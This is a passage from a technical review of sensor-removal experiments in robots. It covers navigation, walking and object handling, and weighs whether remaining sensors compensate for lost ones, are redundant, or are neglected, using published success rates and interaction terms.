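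The removal of the inertial sensor may also have been incomplete. The paper lists the odometry source as a data stream called "/odometry/filtered". According to Nav2's *Smoothing Odometry using Robot Localization*, a guide to widely used robot navigation software, a standard package publishes fused sensor data under that name, usually from wheel encoders and an inertial sensor. If the Mecabot used the package this way, its odometry would have included inertial information.

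The evidence is mixed on whether the odometry already included data from the inertial sensor. The thesis names a different stream, "/odom", which need not contain fused data. But it also refers in one place to "orientation via IMU" (the inertial sensor), although the experiment removed orientation together with the odometry. The robot's configuration files would show which description is correct. Until someone checks them, the small effect of removing the inertial sensor is doubtful evidence that a separate sensor compensated for it.

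### An experiment that would decide the matter

The researchers could test their claim with much the same equipment. They would record ten drives in several rooms, keeping the wheel data separate from the inertial data, and replay each drive with all 16 combinations of the four channels. This would take 160 runs, not many more than the 141 in the thesis. Using ten drives would also show how much the scores vary between drives.

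Gemini's answers would cost only about €400, assuming 1,500 tokens per call, 657 calls per run and the €2.50 per million tokens implied by the thesis budget. Marking the answers would cost extra.

The researchers would use the same prompt wording in every condition, label missing channels as unavailable, and allow the answer "unknown". They could score size estimates by their error in millimetres and movement estimates against the robot's recorded speed and direction. People who didn't know which sensors had been on could mark the identity answers. A different language model could do most of the marking if its marks agreed with theirs on a sample.

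The existing averages already give a rough prediction for the most useful combinations, on the assumption that the effects of single removals simply add up:

| Channels removed | Predicted score | A much lower score would suggest | A much higher score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odometry, inertial and range | Movement, 2.16 | The three channels had been substituting for one another | The channels are useful mainly in combination, or the score cannot fall much further |
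| Camera and inertial | Identity, 1.98 | The inertial sensor had partly replaced the camera | The inertial sensor had misled Gemini without the camera |

The current predictions come from one trial and the old rubrics, so the researchers would make new ones from the new runs. The condition with no sensors would show what Gemini can score from the prompt alone. If removing odometry, inertial and range data together still made little difference with the camera on, the researchers would repeat the comparison with the camera off, because the three channels might matter only then. The 16 combinations already include the conditions needed for this.

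If the movement scores suggested that the range sensor substitutes for odometry, the researchers could test whether Gemini relies more on the range sensor when odometry is missing. They would replace the range readings with false ones, once with odometry available and once without, and compare how much the answers changed. If it does, the false readings should change the answers more when odometry is missing.

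## What have sensor removals shown in robots that navigate and walk?

Gemini did not steer the robot in the self-recognition study. Removing a sensor tests compensation more strictly when the controller does steer, because the robot can crash. *MAMMOTH* (Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram, 2026) tested a robot of this kind in cluttered, forest-like terrain by day and at night.

Their controller, also called MAMMOTH, receives images from a colour camera and a thermal camera, a three-dimensional point cloud from a laser scanner, and the robot's own speed. During training, the researchers hid whole channels at random by dropping their tokens, so the network learned to drive with inputs missing. Its losses in performance are therefore unlikely to come from an unfamiliar replacement value. The researchers then switched off one sensor at a time and let the robot explore for 12 minutes in each condition.

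| Input switched off | Collisions per minute, day | Collisions per minute, night | Undesirable behaviours, day | Undesirable behaviours, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Colour camera | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Thermal camera | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 3D points | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Speed | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

An undesirable behaviour means the robot chose bad ground when better ground was plainly available, or the operator had to take over. With every sensor on, the robot reached its goal 33 per cent of the time by day. The researchers did not measure this rate at night or with sensors removed.

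The effect of each removal depended on the light. Without the colour camera, collisions rose from 0.7 to 1.1 a minute by day but stayed at 0.8 at night, when it was too dark for the camera to capture much. An experimenter who tested only at night might conclude that the camera never helps the robot avoid obstacles.

Without thermal images, the robot had fewer collisions at night, when those images should matter most, but it behaved undesirably more often. Kotian and colleagues conclude that the thermal camera helps the robot judge terrain, while the 3D points help it avoid obstacles.

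Twelve minutes is too short to be confident of most of these differences. A rate of 0.7 amounts to about 8 collisions and a rate of 1.1 to about 13. Even if collisions were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

A further set of runs, with the colour camera and at most one other input, shows what happens when two sensors are missing. These are the collisions per minute at night, with the colour camera and speed reading always on:

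| | 3D points on | 3D points off |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera on | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Thermal camera off | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Removing the 3D points added 0.1 collisions a minute when the thermal camera was on and 1.4 when the camera was off. If each collision scores −1, the interaction term is −0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.9 = −1.3, so the two sensors seem to substitute for each other. Removing either one alone did not show this. Because the same trained controller drove in all four conditions, the result is evidence of compensation and not just of overlapping information.

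The evidence is still modest, because the term is a little over twice its standard error and is the largest of the six that can be calculated from the published figures, which cover three pairs of inputs by day and at night. The other five lie between −0.5 and +0.15. The term for the thermal camera and the 3D points by day is −0.3, but there are too few collisions to show that these two sensors replace each other more at night.

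### Cameras and LiDAR removed together

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) tested simulated robots that had to cross an arena with 20 obstacles. Each robot had two cameras and a LiDAR that measured distance in 32 directions. The researchers switched off the left camera, the right camera or both, with the LiDAR on and with it off, and ran the same 500 episodes in every condition.

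The paper compares four controllers. One has the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and another, SmallWorld, has artificial wiring of similar size. The other two, MobileNet and EfficientNet, use standard image-processing networks. The table gives success rates in per cent and interaction terms calculated from them.

| Controller | Cameras and LiDAR | Cameras only | LiDAR only | Neither | Interaction |
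|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-brain network | 96.6 | 83.8 | 64.6 | 45.2 | −6.6 |
| MobileNet | 86.6 | 83.8 | 56.6 | 41.2 | −12.6 |
| EfficientNet | 85.2 | 84.2 | 44.6 | 36.0 | −7.6 |
| SmallWorld | 88.8 | 71.4 | 53.0 | 36.2 | +0.6 |

For EfficientNet, removing the LiDAR lowers performance by only one point when the cameras are on but by 8.6 points when they are off, so removing only the LiDAR understates how much it can contribute. The pattern is stronger for MobileNet, whose interaction term is more than three times its standard error.

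The fly-brain network's negative term may only reflect the ceiling on its score. With the cameras on, LiDAR cut the network's failure rate from 16.2 to 3.4 per cent, or by about four-fifths. With the cameras off, it cut the rate from 54.8 to 35.4 per cent, or by about a third. LiDAR therefore added fewer points with the cameras on but prevented a larger share of the failures. For MobileNet, LiDAR helped more with the cameras off by either measure, so substitution for the cameras is a better explanation there.

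Even with neither sensor, the robots succeeded in 36 to 45 per cent of episodes. They still received the direction of the goal and could detect collisions, so they could reach it by repeatedly bumping into obstacles and changing course. The fly-brain network averaged 2.3 collisions per episode with all sensors on and 80.5 with neither sensor, a difference largely missing from the success rate.

Which camera mattered more also depended on the controller. With the LiDAR on, the fly-brain network succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time without its left camera and 91.6 per cent without its right. MobileNet relied more on the right camera, succeeding 85.4 per cent of the time without the left and 62.6 per cent without the right. The researchers trained each controller only once, so they cannot tell whether the asymmetry comes from the controller's design or from that training run.

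Removing the LiDAR after training also exaggerated its importance. The fly-brain network's score fell by 12.8 points, but a similar network trained without LiDAR scored 95.2 per cent, only 1.4 points below the one that had it. The value that replaced the LiDAR readings may explain part of the larger drop. The network receives LiDAR distances in a code where zero means that nothing is within 8 metres. If the researchers turned the LiDAR off by sending zeros, as they did with the cameras, the input falsely indicated open space.

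LiDAR partly compensated for missing camera images, but not for misleading ones. With their cameras off and the LiDAR on, MobileNet and EfficientNet reached the goal in 57 and 45 per cent of episodes, respectively. When the researchers covered the arena with unfamiliar, photograph-like textures, neither model ever reached the goal, with or without LiDAR.

### Backups that show in behaviour or software

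A robot can also compensate for a lost camera by moving. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes a robot with three cameras, one of which failed during a run. The robot stopped, turned about 180 degrees to point a working camera at the goal, and drove on. In tests with sudden camera loss, robots with two cameras reached the goal 74 per cent of the time, those with three 85 per cent and those with four 92 per cent. The turn is better evidence of compensation than the success rates, because it shows how the robot used a working camera after the failure.

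Some engineers program the switch between sensors themselves. *KILVO* (2026) presents software that estimates a humanoid robot's position from its cameras, LiDAR, joints and inertial sensor. During a walk, the researchers cut off the camera data and then the LiDAR data, and the software kept estimating the position from joint and inertial readings alone. In another test, it did the same during a ten-second LiDAR failure but stopped building a map.

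An agent can also cope with losing an input without replacing it. Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, gave a controller with a depth camera a planned route as an extra input. In training, some routes contained detours or ran into obstacles. When the route was missing in the test, the controller did about as well as one that had never had a route. Nothing made up for the efficiency that a good route brings, but the controller avoided the further drop in performance that often follows when an input is removed after training.

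### Tasks that hardly need one of the senses

Researchers had to ask whether a navigation task requires its sensors at all before they could interpret small losses in performance. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained agents to follow written directions through photographs of real houses. Some agents received both images and directions, while others received zeros in place of one or both. Every agent also received its previous action and the available moves. In houses not seen in training, an agent with directions but no images succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for the agent with both.

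This result occurred because the complete agent was gaining little from either images or directions, not because one compensated for the other. An agent with neither input still succeeded 17.1 per cent of the time, because it could learn regularities in the routes. For example, the routes seldom turned left immediately after turning right, and they had a typical number of forward steps.

The training method also affected the results. These agents had practised only along correct routes, whatever moves they chose. Thomason and colleagues also trained agents that followed their own choices and learned the best next move from wherever they ended up. With this training, the complete agent did clearly better than the others. The table shows results for both training methods, and for a task in which the agent had to approach a fridge, a microwave or a rubbish bin in a simulated kitchen.

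| Task and training | Images and text | Images only | Text only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in new houses, practice on correct routes | 19.6% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 17.1% | −2.0 |
| Directions in new houses, practice on own choices | 21.8% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 3.2% | −2.2 |
| Named object in familiar kitchens | 77.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 4.5% | +42.6 |

The first two interaction terms are almost equal, but the agents differ greatly in how much they benefit from the inputs. Agents that practiced on correct routes gained little from either input, while those that practiced on their own choices gained about 10 points from each input alone and almost 19 from both together. An interaction term near zero can therefore mean that an agent uses both inputs separately or that it hardly uses either, and the individual scores are needed to distinguish the two cases.

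In the kitchen task, images and text complement each other because the text names the object and the image shows where it is. An agent without images cannot find anything, but an agent without text can still walk up to one of the three objects and may pick the right one.

The same researchers found that better data can remove such shortcuts. On one set of questions about simulated homes, a model given no view of the home answered 48.8 per cent correctly, compared with 64.0 per cent for the full model. It had learned the most common answers, such as that bathtubs are grey. On another set, whose makers had randomised the scenes, models with only one input scored 42 to 44 per cent, close to the 41.7 per cent expected from guessing, while the full models scored 88 to 89 per cent.

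Results from more recent navigators built on language models are ambiguous in the same way. *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) reports a system that succeeded in 47 of 100 episodes of a similar route-following task. Removing the robot's own camera views lowered its success rate by 16 points, removing a map seen from above lowered it by 5, and removing a graph of the places visited lowered it by 3. With only 100 episodes, the two smaller drops could be due to chance. Removing a coordinate grid changed nothing, but the paper rightly does not treat this as proof that the grid is redundant in other models or environments.

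*General-Purpose Robotic Navigation via LVLM-Orchestrated Perception, Reasoning, and Acting* (2025) reports that a robot without direct images could still travel to particular places, but answered questions about its surroundings much less accurately. The robot still had written descriptions of the camera's images, so its success in travelling is weak evidence that it can do without a camera.

### Blind agents that remember where they have been

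In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents without vision. The agents had to reach a given point in a house they had never visited, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start, while sensing only their own position and heading. They reached it in 95.1 per cent of episodes. Another team's agent, which had a depth camera and was trained on more data, succeeded about as often (94.0 per cent).

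The success rate understates how much vision helps. The agents had up to 2,000 steps, and even a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets, with a hint about which way to turn, succeeded every time. The benefit of vision is clearer in a score that also reflects path length, on which the sighted agent scored 83.0, the blind agents 62.9, and the simple program 46.

The blind agents needed memory to succeed. Agents limited to their latest observation almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving as memory increased to about 1,000 past steps. The agents had no collision sensor, but a simple classifier could identify from their memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the last move had hit something. They had apparently learned to detect when a forward step moved them less than it should.

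Their memory also contained information about the layout of the house. After an agent reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues copied its memory into a second blind agent and sent that agent along the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0 on the path measure. Similar agents that started with an empty memory scored only 13 points lower, so the 85.0 alone overstates the benefit of the memory. The researchers could also reconstruct rough floor plans from the memory, which matched the real ones much better than plans from an untrained network's memory.

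The blind agents learned a slower way to do the task, using remembered positions and collisions in place of some visual information, rather than compensating for a loss. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that sighted agents had maps like those of the blind agents. They suggest that sight allows an easier solution, which leaves the learner little reason to build a map. If so, a sighted agent that suddenly went blind might have no map to fall back on, and the blind agents' success would be weak evidence of how it would cope.

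A familiar setting can hide the loss of a sense. In a further control, the researchers trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It memorised the shortest paths and succeeded every time in that house, but it never succeeded in a new one.

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) tested whether an agent that solved simulated mazes relied on such internal information. When they disturbed the parts of its internal activity that contained the most information about its behaviour, its navigation became much worse. This result is better evidence that an agent depends on its internal model of space than a reconstructed floor plan is.

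### Which body senses does a walking robot need?

Legged robots pose a similar problem inside the body, because many of their readings overlap. Yu and colleagues ranked nine kinds of feedback in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to trot, to bound and to get up after a fall. Instead of removing signals one at a time, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input influences the controller's actions:

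*influence = (current reading − baseline) × average slope of the action between the two*

The slope is the change in the action per unit change in the reading, and the baseline was zero. The researchers added up the sizes of these influences over all the robot's actions, averaged the sums over the readings of each kind, and expressed each average as a share of the total.

The method can overlook a backup, so a low share of influence doesn't show that a signal would be useless if another failed. One example is the gripper that uses its camera when there is an image and its joint angles otherwise. When both channels read 10 centimetres, changing the camera's reading changes the movement by the same amount, while changing the joints' reading has no effect. The method therefore assigns the camera 100 per cent of the influence and the joints none, although the gripper would use the joints if the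 camera failed.

In the walking robot, four kinds of feedback accounted for about 80 per cent of the total: the joint angles, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity. Joint speeds, joint torques, foot positions, foot contacts and the body's position made up the rest. Yu and colleagues then trained new controllers on only the first four kinds. Averaged over several measures, the new controllers performed 94.7 per cent as well as those using all the feedback in getting up, 99.1 per cent as well in trotting and 93.7 per cent as well in bounding.

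Controllers trained only on the other five kinds could barely move forward, reaching 11.7 per cent of the speed of controllers trained on the full set in trotting and 5.9 per cent in bounding. In getting up, however, the selected controller did about as well as the others, although training produced a successful one much less often.

The robot can therefore learn these movements without the five lower-ranked signals, although a robot trained on all nine might still rely on them. The four-signal controllers also had an advantage in the comparison, because they started training from poses the researchers chose to suit each movement, while the nine-signal controllers started from random poses.

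Some of the lower-ranked signals are partly redundant. Foot positions, for instance, can be calculated from the joint angles. Foot contact may have ranked low because the controllers also received a clock signal that marked the phase of each stride, and on firm ground a regular stride makes the moment of contact predictable. The researchers left the clock out of the main ranking. When they included it, it accounted for 28 per cent of the influence in trotting and 38 per cent in bounding, more than any kind of feedback. Contact sensing could be more important on soft or muddy ground, which the researchers did not test.

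### Falling back on touch when the terrain map fails

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case of compensation in a walking robot. The four-legged robot, ANYmal, combines proprioception with a map of the ground ahead, which it builds from camera or LiDAR data. The researchers covered those sensors, so that the controller received random noise instead of terrain heights, and commanded the robot to climb two steps.

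ANYmal lifted its feet in time to avoid touching the front of the steps when its sensors were uncovered. When they were covered, it hit the first step, then changed its gait and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance and lowered its hind legs softly.

The researchers could also track changes inside the controller, because during training they had fitted it with a decoder that turns its internal state into an estimate of the ground's shape. When the covered robot's foot struck the step, this estimate rose. This is compensation in the strict sense, because a signal from the body replaced the terrain map while the weights stayed the same.

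Noise was a suitable replacement because the controller had learned during training to walk when the terrain readings were useless. In a tenth of the training episodes, the researchers made the readings so noisy that they contained almost no information, and in a further 30 per cent they shifted the readings by large amounts.

Touch cannot warn a robot about terrain before contact, however. Miki and colleagues compared their controller, with its sensors working, with an earlier one that had only proprioception. The earlier controller started to fail at steps of 20 centimetres. The new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres and walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier one. The controllers differ in other ways too, so these figures give only a rough idea of what ANYmal loses when its sensors are covered. The covered-sensor test was a demonstration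 without a success rate.

Gaps are harder than steps because a robot that detects a gap with its foot may already be falling. *VB-Com* (2025) notes that earlier methods had not shown the rapid recovery needed after stepping into an unseen gap. It presents a humanoid controller for such situations that combines a vision-based policy with a blind one.

The ANYmal controller accounted for uncertainty about the terrain only indirectly, and its designers suggested estimating it explicitly. *PROOF* (2026) does this with a controller that predicts the terrain from depth images, estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and suppresses the visual input when it becomes unreliable. In tests, a real four-legged robot using this controller crossed obstacles even with severely corrupted images.

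A robot can also build a terrain map without cameras or LiDAR. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) describes a method that estimates the robot's position and the height of the ground from its joints, inertial sensor and foot forces. The map can include only ground the feet have touched. When a robot relies on proprioception alone, slips and small sensor errors accumulate and its estimated position drifts, which may eventually make the walking controller unstable.

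## What have sensor removals shown in robots that handle objects?

When ANYmal's terrain map failed, it felt its way up a step with its feet. Robots that handle objects can use touch in a similar way, and researchers often test them by removing touch or vision. A camera shows where a cup is before the hand gets there, while fingertip pads register nothing until the fingers close. The closed fingers then hide part of the cup from the camera, but the pads measure how hard they are pressing and detect whether the cup is slipping. The two senses overlap only at certain moments, such as when both can show whether the gripper has hold of the cup. One might replace the other then, but touch cannot find a cup across the table.

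*VT-WAM* (2026) describes a robot that lost contact with a vase it was wiping when the surface under the vase moved down. The image from its wrist camera hardly changed, so the camera alone could not reliably show that the robot had to press again.

### The same removal before and after contact

In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra steers a robot arm that has to push a tube into a hole. The arm succeeded 99 per cent of the time with touch and 31 per cent without it. In a recorded attempt without touch, the arm kept trying at almost the same angle and position, and the tube was still not in after 300 steps. With touch, it gradually changed the tube's tilt and position, and finished at step 191. Losing touch apparently did little harm on the way to the hole and a great deal once the tube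 met resistance. (The model's written guidance also differed between the two conditions, so the missing sensor may not account for the whole gap.)

Averaging errors over a whole attempt can hide a switch from one sense to another. Suppose a robot arm spends 150 steps moving to a hole and 50 steps at it. Removing the camera puts the arm's movements off by 4 millimetres only on the way, and removing touch puts them off by the same amount only at the hole. The arm therefore switches from the camera to touch on contact. But the average errors, 3 millimetres without the camera and 1 without touch, would make it look as if the arm used both senses throughout and relied on the camera three times as much. An experimenter could detect the switch by removing touch only before contact in some attempts and only after contact in others.

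Some controllers learn such a switch in training. In *Long-VLA* (2025), a controller learned which of two cameras to ignore at each stage. It ignored the gripper camera 87 per cent of the time while the arm moved towards an object, but only 3 per cent while the arm handled one. *TacForeSight* (2026) describes a wiping robot that varies the weight it gives to touch as contact changes. When the researchers replaced this adjustable weighting with a plain combination of the two senses, the robot took 4.06 seconds to recover from a disturbance, instead of 2.56.

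*GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) compares attempts with and without touch from the same starting scene. Touch raised the success rate from 30 to 90 per cent in one task, from 60 to 100 in another and from 80 to 100 in a third, although these examples were picked from the tasks that touch improved. In one task, the arm had to pull a key out of a lock. Without touch, it kept turning the key at the same depth. With touch, it eased off the twist when the pressure pattern on its fingers became distorted, and pulled once the pattern was round again. These results are evidence that touch supplied something vision did not, so they don't support redundancy, compensation or neglect.

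### Touch and the wrist camera removed together

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They trained a real robot arm with a wrist camera, with touch pads, with both and with neither. Two other cameras, one viewing the whole scene, stayed on throughout. The arm had to fetch a marker from an opaque bag, insert a plug, or pick up an eraser and wipe a whiteboard. Each success rate comes from 60 attempts, and the interaction terms are calculated from those rates.

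| Task | Wrist camera and touch | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from a bag | 71.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 21.7% | −38 |
| Plug | 50.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 15.0% | −15 |
| Whiteboard | 65.0% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 21.7% | −32 |

All three terms are negative, so touch and the wrist camera can stand in for each other. The terms for the bag and the whiteboard are about three times their standard error, but the term for the plug could easily be due to chance. A ceiling on the score is an unlikely explanation for the negative terms, because in the bag task touch also prevented a smaller share of failures when there was a wrist camera (43 per cent) than when there wasn't (77 per cent).

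Each arm trained with the sensors it had in the test, so this design can provide evidence of redundancy but cannot show compensation. Yang and colleagues do not claim to show compensation. They asked whether a builder can fit touch pads instead of a wrist camera. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

For the whiteboard, Yang and colleagues recorded the two stages of the task separately:

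| Stage | Wrist camera and touch | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the eraser | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Then wiped the board | 39 of 42 | 28 of 31 | 43 of 48 | 13 of 23 |

Touch and a wrist camera were close to interchangeable for wiping the board, but much less so for picking up the eraser. Once the arm held the eraser, it wiped the board about 90 per cent of the time with either sense. Touch had a higher overall success rate, 72 per cent against 47, entirely because the arm picked up the eraser more often with it. The second row needs some caution, since the arms that rarely picked up the eraser may have done so only from easy positions.

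Touch made less difference in other tasks. With the wrist camera on, the arm put a rigid block in a box in 15 of 25 attempts both with and without touch. It put a straw through the lid of a cup in 39 of 60 attempts with touch and 26 without, even though the opening was clearly visible. The result for the block could mean either that the camera compensated for the loss of touch or that the task never required touch.

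The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of task. *ManiFeel* (2025) describes a robot that had to pick up a golf ball and not the table-tennis ball beside it, sometimes in dim light. The robot took the wrong ball, felt its surface and tried again. In *TouchWorld* (2026), removing touch from a robot hand reduced performance across six tasks more than removing its planner or any other part tested, but those tasks included precise insertion and handling soft objects. Cameras can do little to make up for missing touch on tasks like these.

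### A robot with anaesthetised fingers

Mandil and Ghalamzan E. (2023), in *Multi-Modal World Model for Physical Robot Interactions*, removed senses from networks that predict what a robot will sense next. Their robot arm pushed objects across a table with a fingertip that measured force at 16 points. Each network predicted the next images from recent images, touch readings and the planned movement, and some also predicted the next touch readings. The networks did not control the arm, so prediction errors could not affect the push.

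In one set of tests, the robot pushed clusters of household objects, and touch made almost no difference. The average error per pixel was 0.0100 for a network with vision alone and 0.0099 for the best networks with touch. Mandil and Ghalamzan E. then had the robot push a single heavy box with sandpaper stuck to different parts of its underside. The box always looked the same but turned differently depending on where the sandpaper was. Touch helped most on long pushes, where the hidden friction had time to change the outcome.

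The researchers trained each kind of network ten times. They then "anaesthetised" the fingertip by replacing its readings during the test, without changing the trained networks. The table gives the average error per pixel on the long pushes.

| Network | Touch working | Touch anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| Vision, with touch as an extra input | 0.0095 | 0.0113 |
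| Separate linked networks for vision and touch | 0.0093 | 0.0108 |
| The same, with fewer parameters | 0.0091 | 0.0113 |
| One network for both | 0.0101 | 0.0217 |

Touch reduced the error in the images by up to 12 per cent. That figure understates its value because most pixels show a stationary table. The single network for both senses produced blurrier images than some of the others but showed the box's position most accurately.

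According to the paper, the anaesthetised networks fell back to the level of the vision-only network. Its figures show slightly higher errors than the vision-only network's, and the single network's error was twice as high. The value substituted for the sensor readings probably contributed to these errors. The text describes it as the reading for no contact, while a caption describes it as the average reading. Either could have given the networks false information.

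These results don't suggest that vision compensated for touch. A camera above the table cannot see sandpaper under a box, so vision could not replace touch. Training with touch also had no lasting benefit for the networks, though it did for the agents that learned to follow a cable.

Mandil and Ghalamzan E. also blocked the images and examined the touch predictions. With both senses working, the linked networks predicted touch with an average error of 0.0167, compared with 0.0452 for a network that had only touch. With vision blocked, the linked networks' predictions went flat and missed the sudden rises in force. The researchers show this in graphs of three pushes but give no error rate. Each sense improved predictions of the other while both worked, but the remaining sense did not make up for the loss in either test. These results suggest the opposite of the researchers' conclusion that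 one sense can "partially compensate" for missing information in the other.

### Cameras in vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and many also receive joint readings. An experimenter can therefore remove an external camera, a wrist camera, the joint readings or the instruction. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

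Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, replaced the outside camera's picture with black frames in three trained models. The models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts, but almost never when the wrist camera's picture was black too. The models may have compensated by relying more on the wrist camera, or they may have relied mostly on it all along. Blacking out only the wrist camera would help to distinguish these possibilities.

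*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) reports that test for another model, with 1,200 attempts per condition. Success fell from 80.5 to 66.6 per cent when the researchers blacked out the outside camera, to 69.7 per cent when they replaced its picture with noise, and to 0.2 per cent when they blacked out the wrist camera. If removing both cameras leaves a score of zero, the interaction term is 80.5 − 66.6 − 0.2 + 0 = +13.7. The outside camera helps only while the wrist camera works, which is complementarity. Removing the outside camera therefore caused only a small loss because the model relied on it little. However, the tests placed that camera in unfamiliar positions, and the model might rely on it more in the position used in training.

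Some models depend less on a wrist camera. Without one, a small controller in *Let It Be Simple* still succeeded in 88 to 96 per cent of attempts in three groups of LIBERO tasks, and in 53.2 per cent in a fourth group with longer tasks. The remaining inputs were enough for most of the shorter tasks, which is evidence of redundancy there. When researchers in *TAVIS* (2026) retrained controllers for a simulated robot without wrist cameras, average success fell from 47.1 to 27.5 per cent with a moving head camera and from 38.8 to 22.5 per cent with a fixed one. Even after retraining, the head camera did not make up for the loss of the wrist cameras, though each figure comes from a single training run.

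Removing part of a camera's image is a more precise test than removing the whole camera. Suh and colleagues erased only the robot's own arm and palm from the outside camera's images. The model π0.5 then succeeded in 63.3 per cent of attempts with joint readings and 18.7 per cent without them. The joint readings give the position of the arm that the camera no longer shows, so this is good evidence that they compensate for the missing view, and better evidence than a small loss after removing a whole camera. It would be conclusive if the two versions did equally well with the arm visible.

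The same experiment also shows the limits of compensation. When Suh and colleagues erased the objects from the wrist camera's images, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7 per cent of attempts with or without joint readings, and a second model, GR00T, never succeeded. Joint angles contain no information about where a cup is, but they still reduced π0.5's unwanted contacts from 12.6 to 9.5 per cent of steps. A remaining sense can therefore reduce some effects of a loss even if it doesn't help the robot complete the task.

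### Robots that do better without joint readings

Separate studies have removed joint readings from the model π0, one after training and one before. *ReViP* (2026) masked them in a trained model, and average success on LIBERO fell from 94.2 to 90.5 per cent. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, a version trained without them scored 94.5 per cent, compared with 93.8 for a version trained with them. These results support redundancy, because the other inputs are enough for the tasks. They do not show whether the trained model did not use the readings or compensated for their loss. The 3.7-point drop suggests that it used them a little, unless the mask itself caused the drop.

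LIBERO closely resembles the training data. When the second study changed the working height of real robots (described earlier), only those without position readings still managed their tasks. One task was to put a pen in a holder on a table that was 80 centimetres high in training.

In a further test with the pen, the researchers left the position readings in but shifted them to allow for the new height of the table. The robot succeeded in all 60 attempts, where it had failed every time before. This showed that it had learned to reach for a certain height instead of for the pen. It relied on its position readings so heavily that they overrode what its cameras showed, which is the opposite of neglect. In the terms of Paclet and Duprat, the cameras and the position readings are degenerate channels, not redundant ones.

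Removing the readings helped when the controller specified each movement relative to the hand's current position. When the controller specified joint angles or absolute positions, the robot without readings failed every attempt at new heights or with the holder moved. At an unchanged height, success did not differ.

An extra camera can mislead a robot in the same way. With the table at 100 centimetres, removing the overhead camera raised the success rate of the robot without position readings from 0 to 100 per cent. With the pen holder moved by 20 centimetres, the same removal raised success from 0 to 80 per cent. The wrist cameras already provided the necessary information and the overhead view had been interfering, so the wrist cameras had no loss to compensate for.

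Other controllers need their joint readings even in familiar scenes. Without them, the controller in *Let It Be Simple* succeeded in 44.0 per cent of attempts in one group of LIBERO tasks, 18.2 per cent in another and 2.0 per cent in the group with long tasks. Images of LIBERO's fixed scenes contain much of the same information as the joint readings, so the two are redundant, but the controller did not use the images to compensate for the missing readings.

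### Instructions that change nothing

Fei and colleagues also gave models a blank instruction. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT hardly changed on the LIBERO-Object tasks. Each of these tasks always has the same arrangement of objects, so the picture alone can show which one the robot should pick up. The model may have used the picture to make up for the missing instruction, or it may ignore the instruction even when it is given one.

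To decide between them, the researchers changed the instruction instead of removing it, for example by asking for the tomato sauce when the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object. A model that used its instruction whenever it had one would at least have reached for the sauce, so this result supports neglect. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly reports that models produced the same movements when the instruction was corrupted or replaced with meaningless text.

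These models can use language. All tasks in the LIBERO-Goal group start from the same scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something". The model π0 then succeeded in 43.4 per cent of attempts in LIBERO-Object but only 2.2 per cent in LIBERO-Goal.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped instructions in two kinds of scene. Their first model carried out the new instruction in 97 per cent of attempts where only the instruction identified the task, and in none where the arrangement of objects did. A single model trained on both kinds of scene gave almost the same results, 98 per cent and 0 per cent. So whether a model neglects its instructions can depend on the scene, even when its weights stay the same.

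A second model, π0.5, behaved differently in the scenes where the first had ignored the new instruction. It carried out the new task in 28 per cent of attempts and completed neither the new task nor the old one in 42 per cent. The instruction affected its actions, but it could not resolve the conflict between the instruction and the scene. Blanking the instruction would not have revealed this failure, because the conflict arises only when both cues are present.

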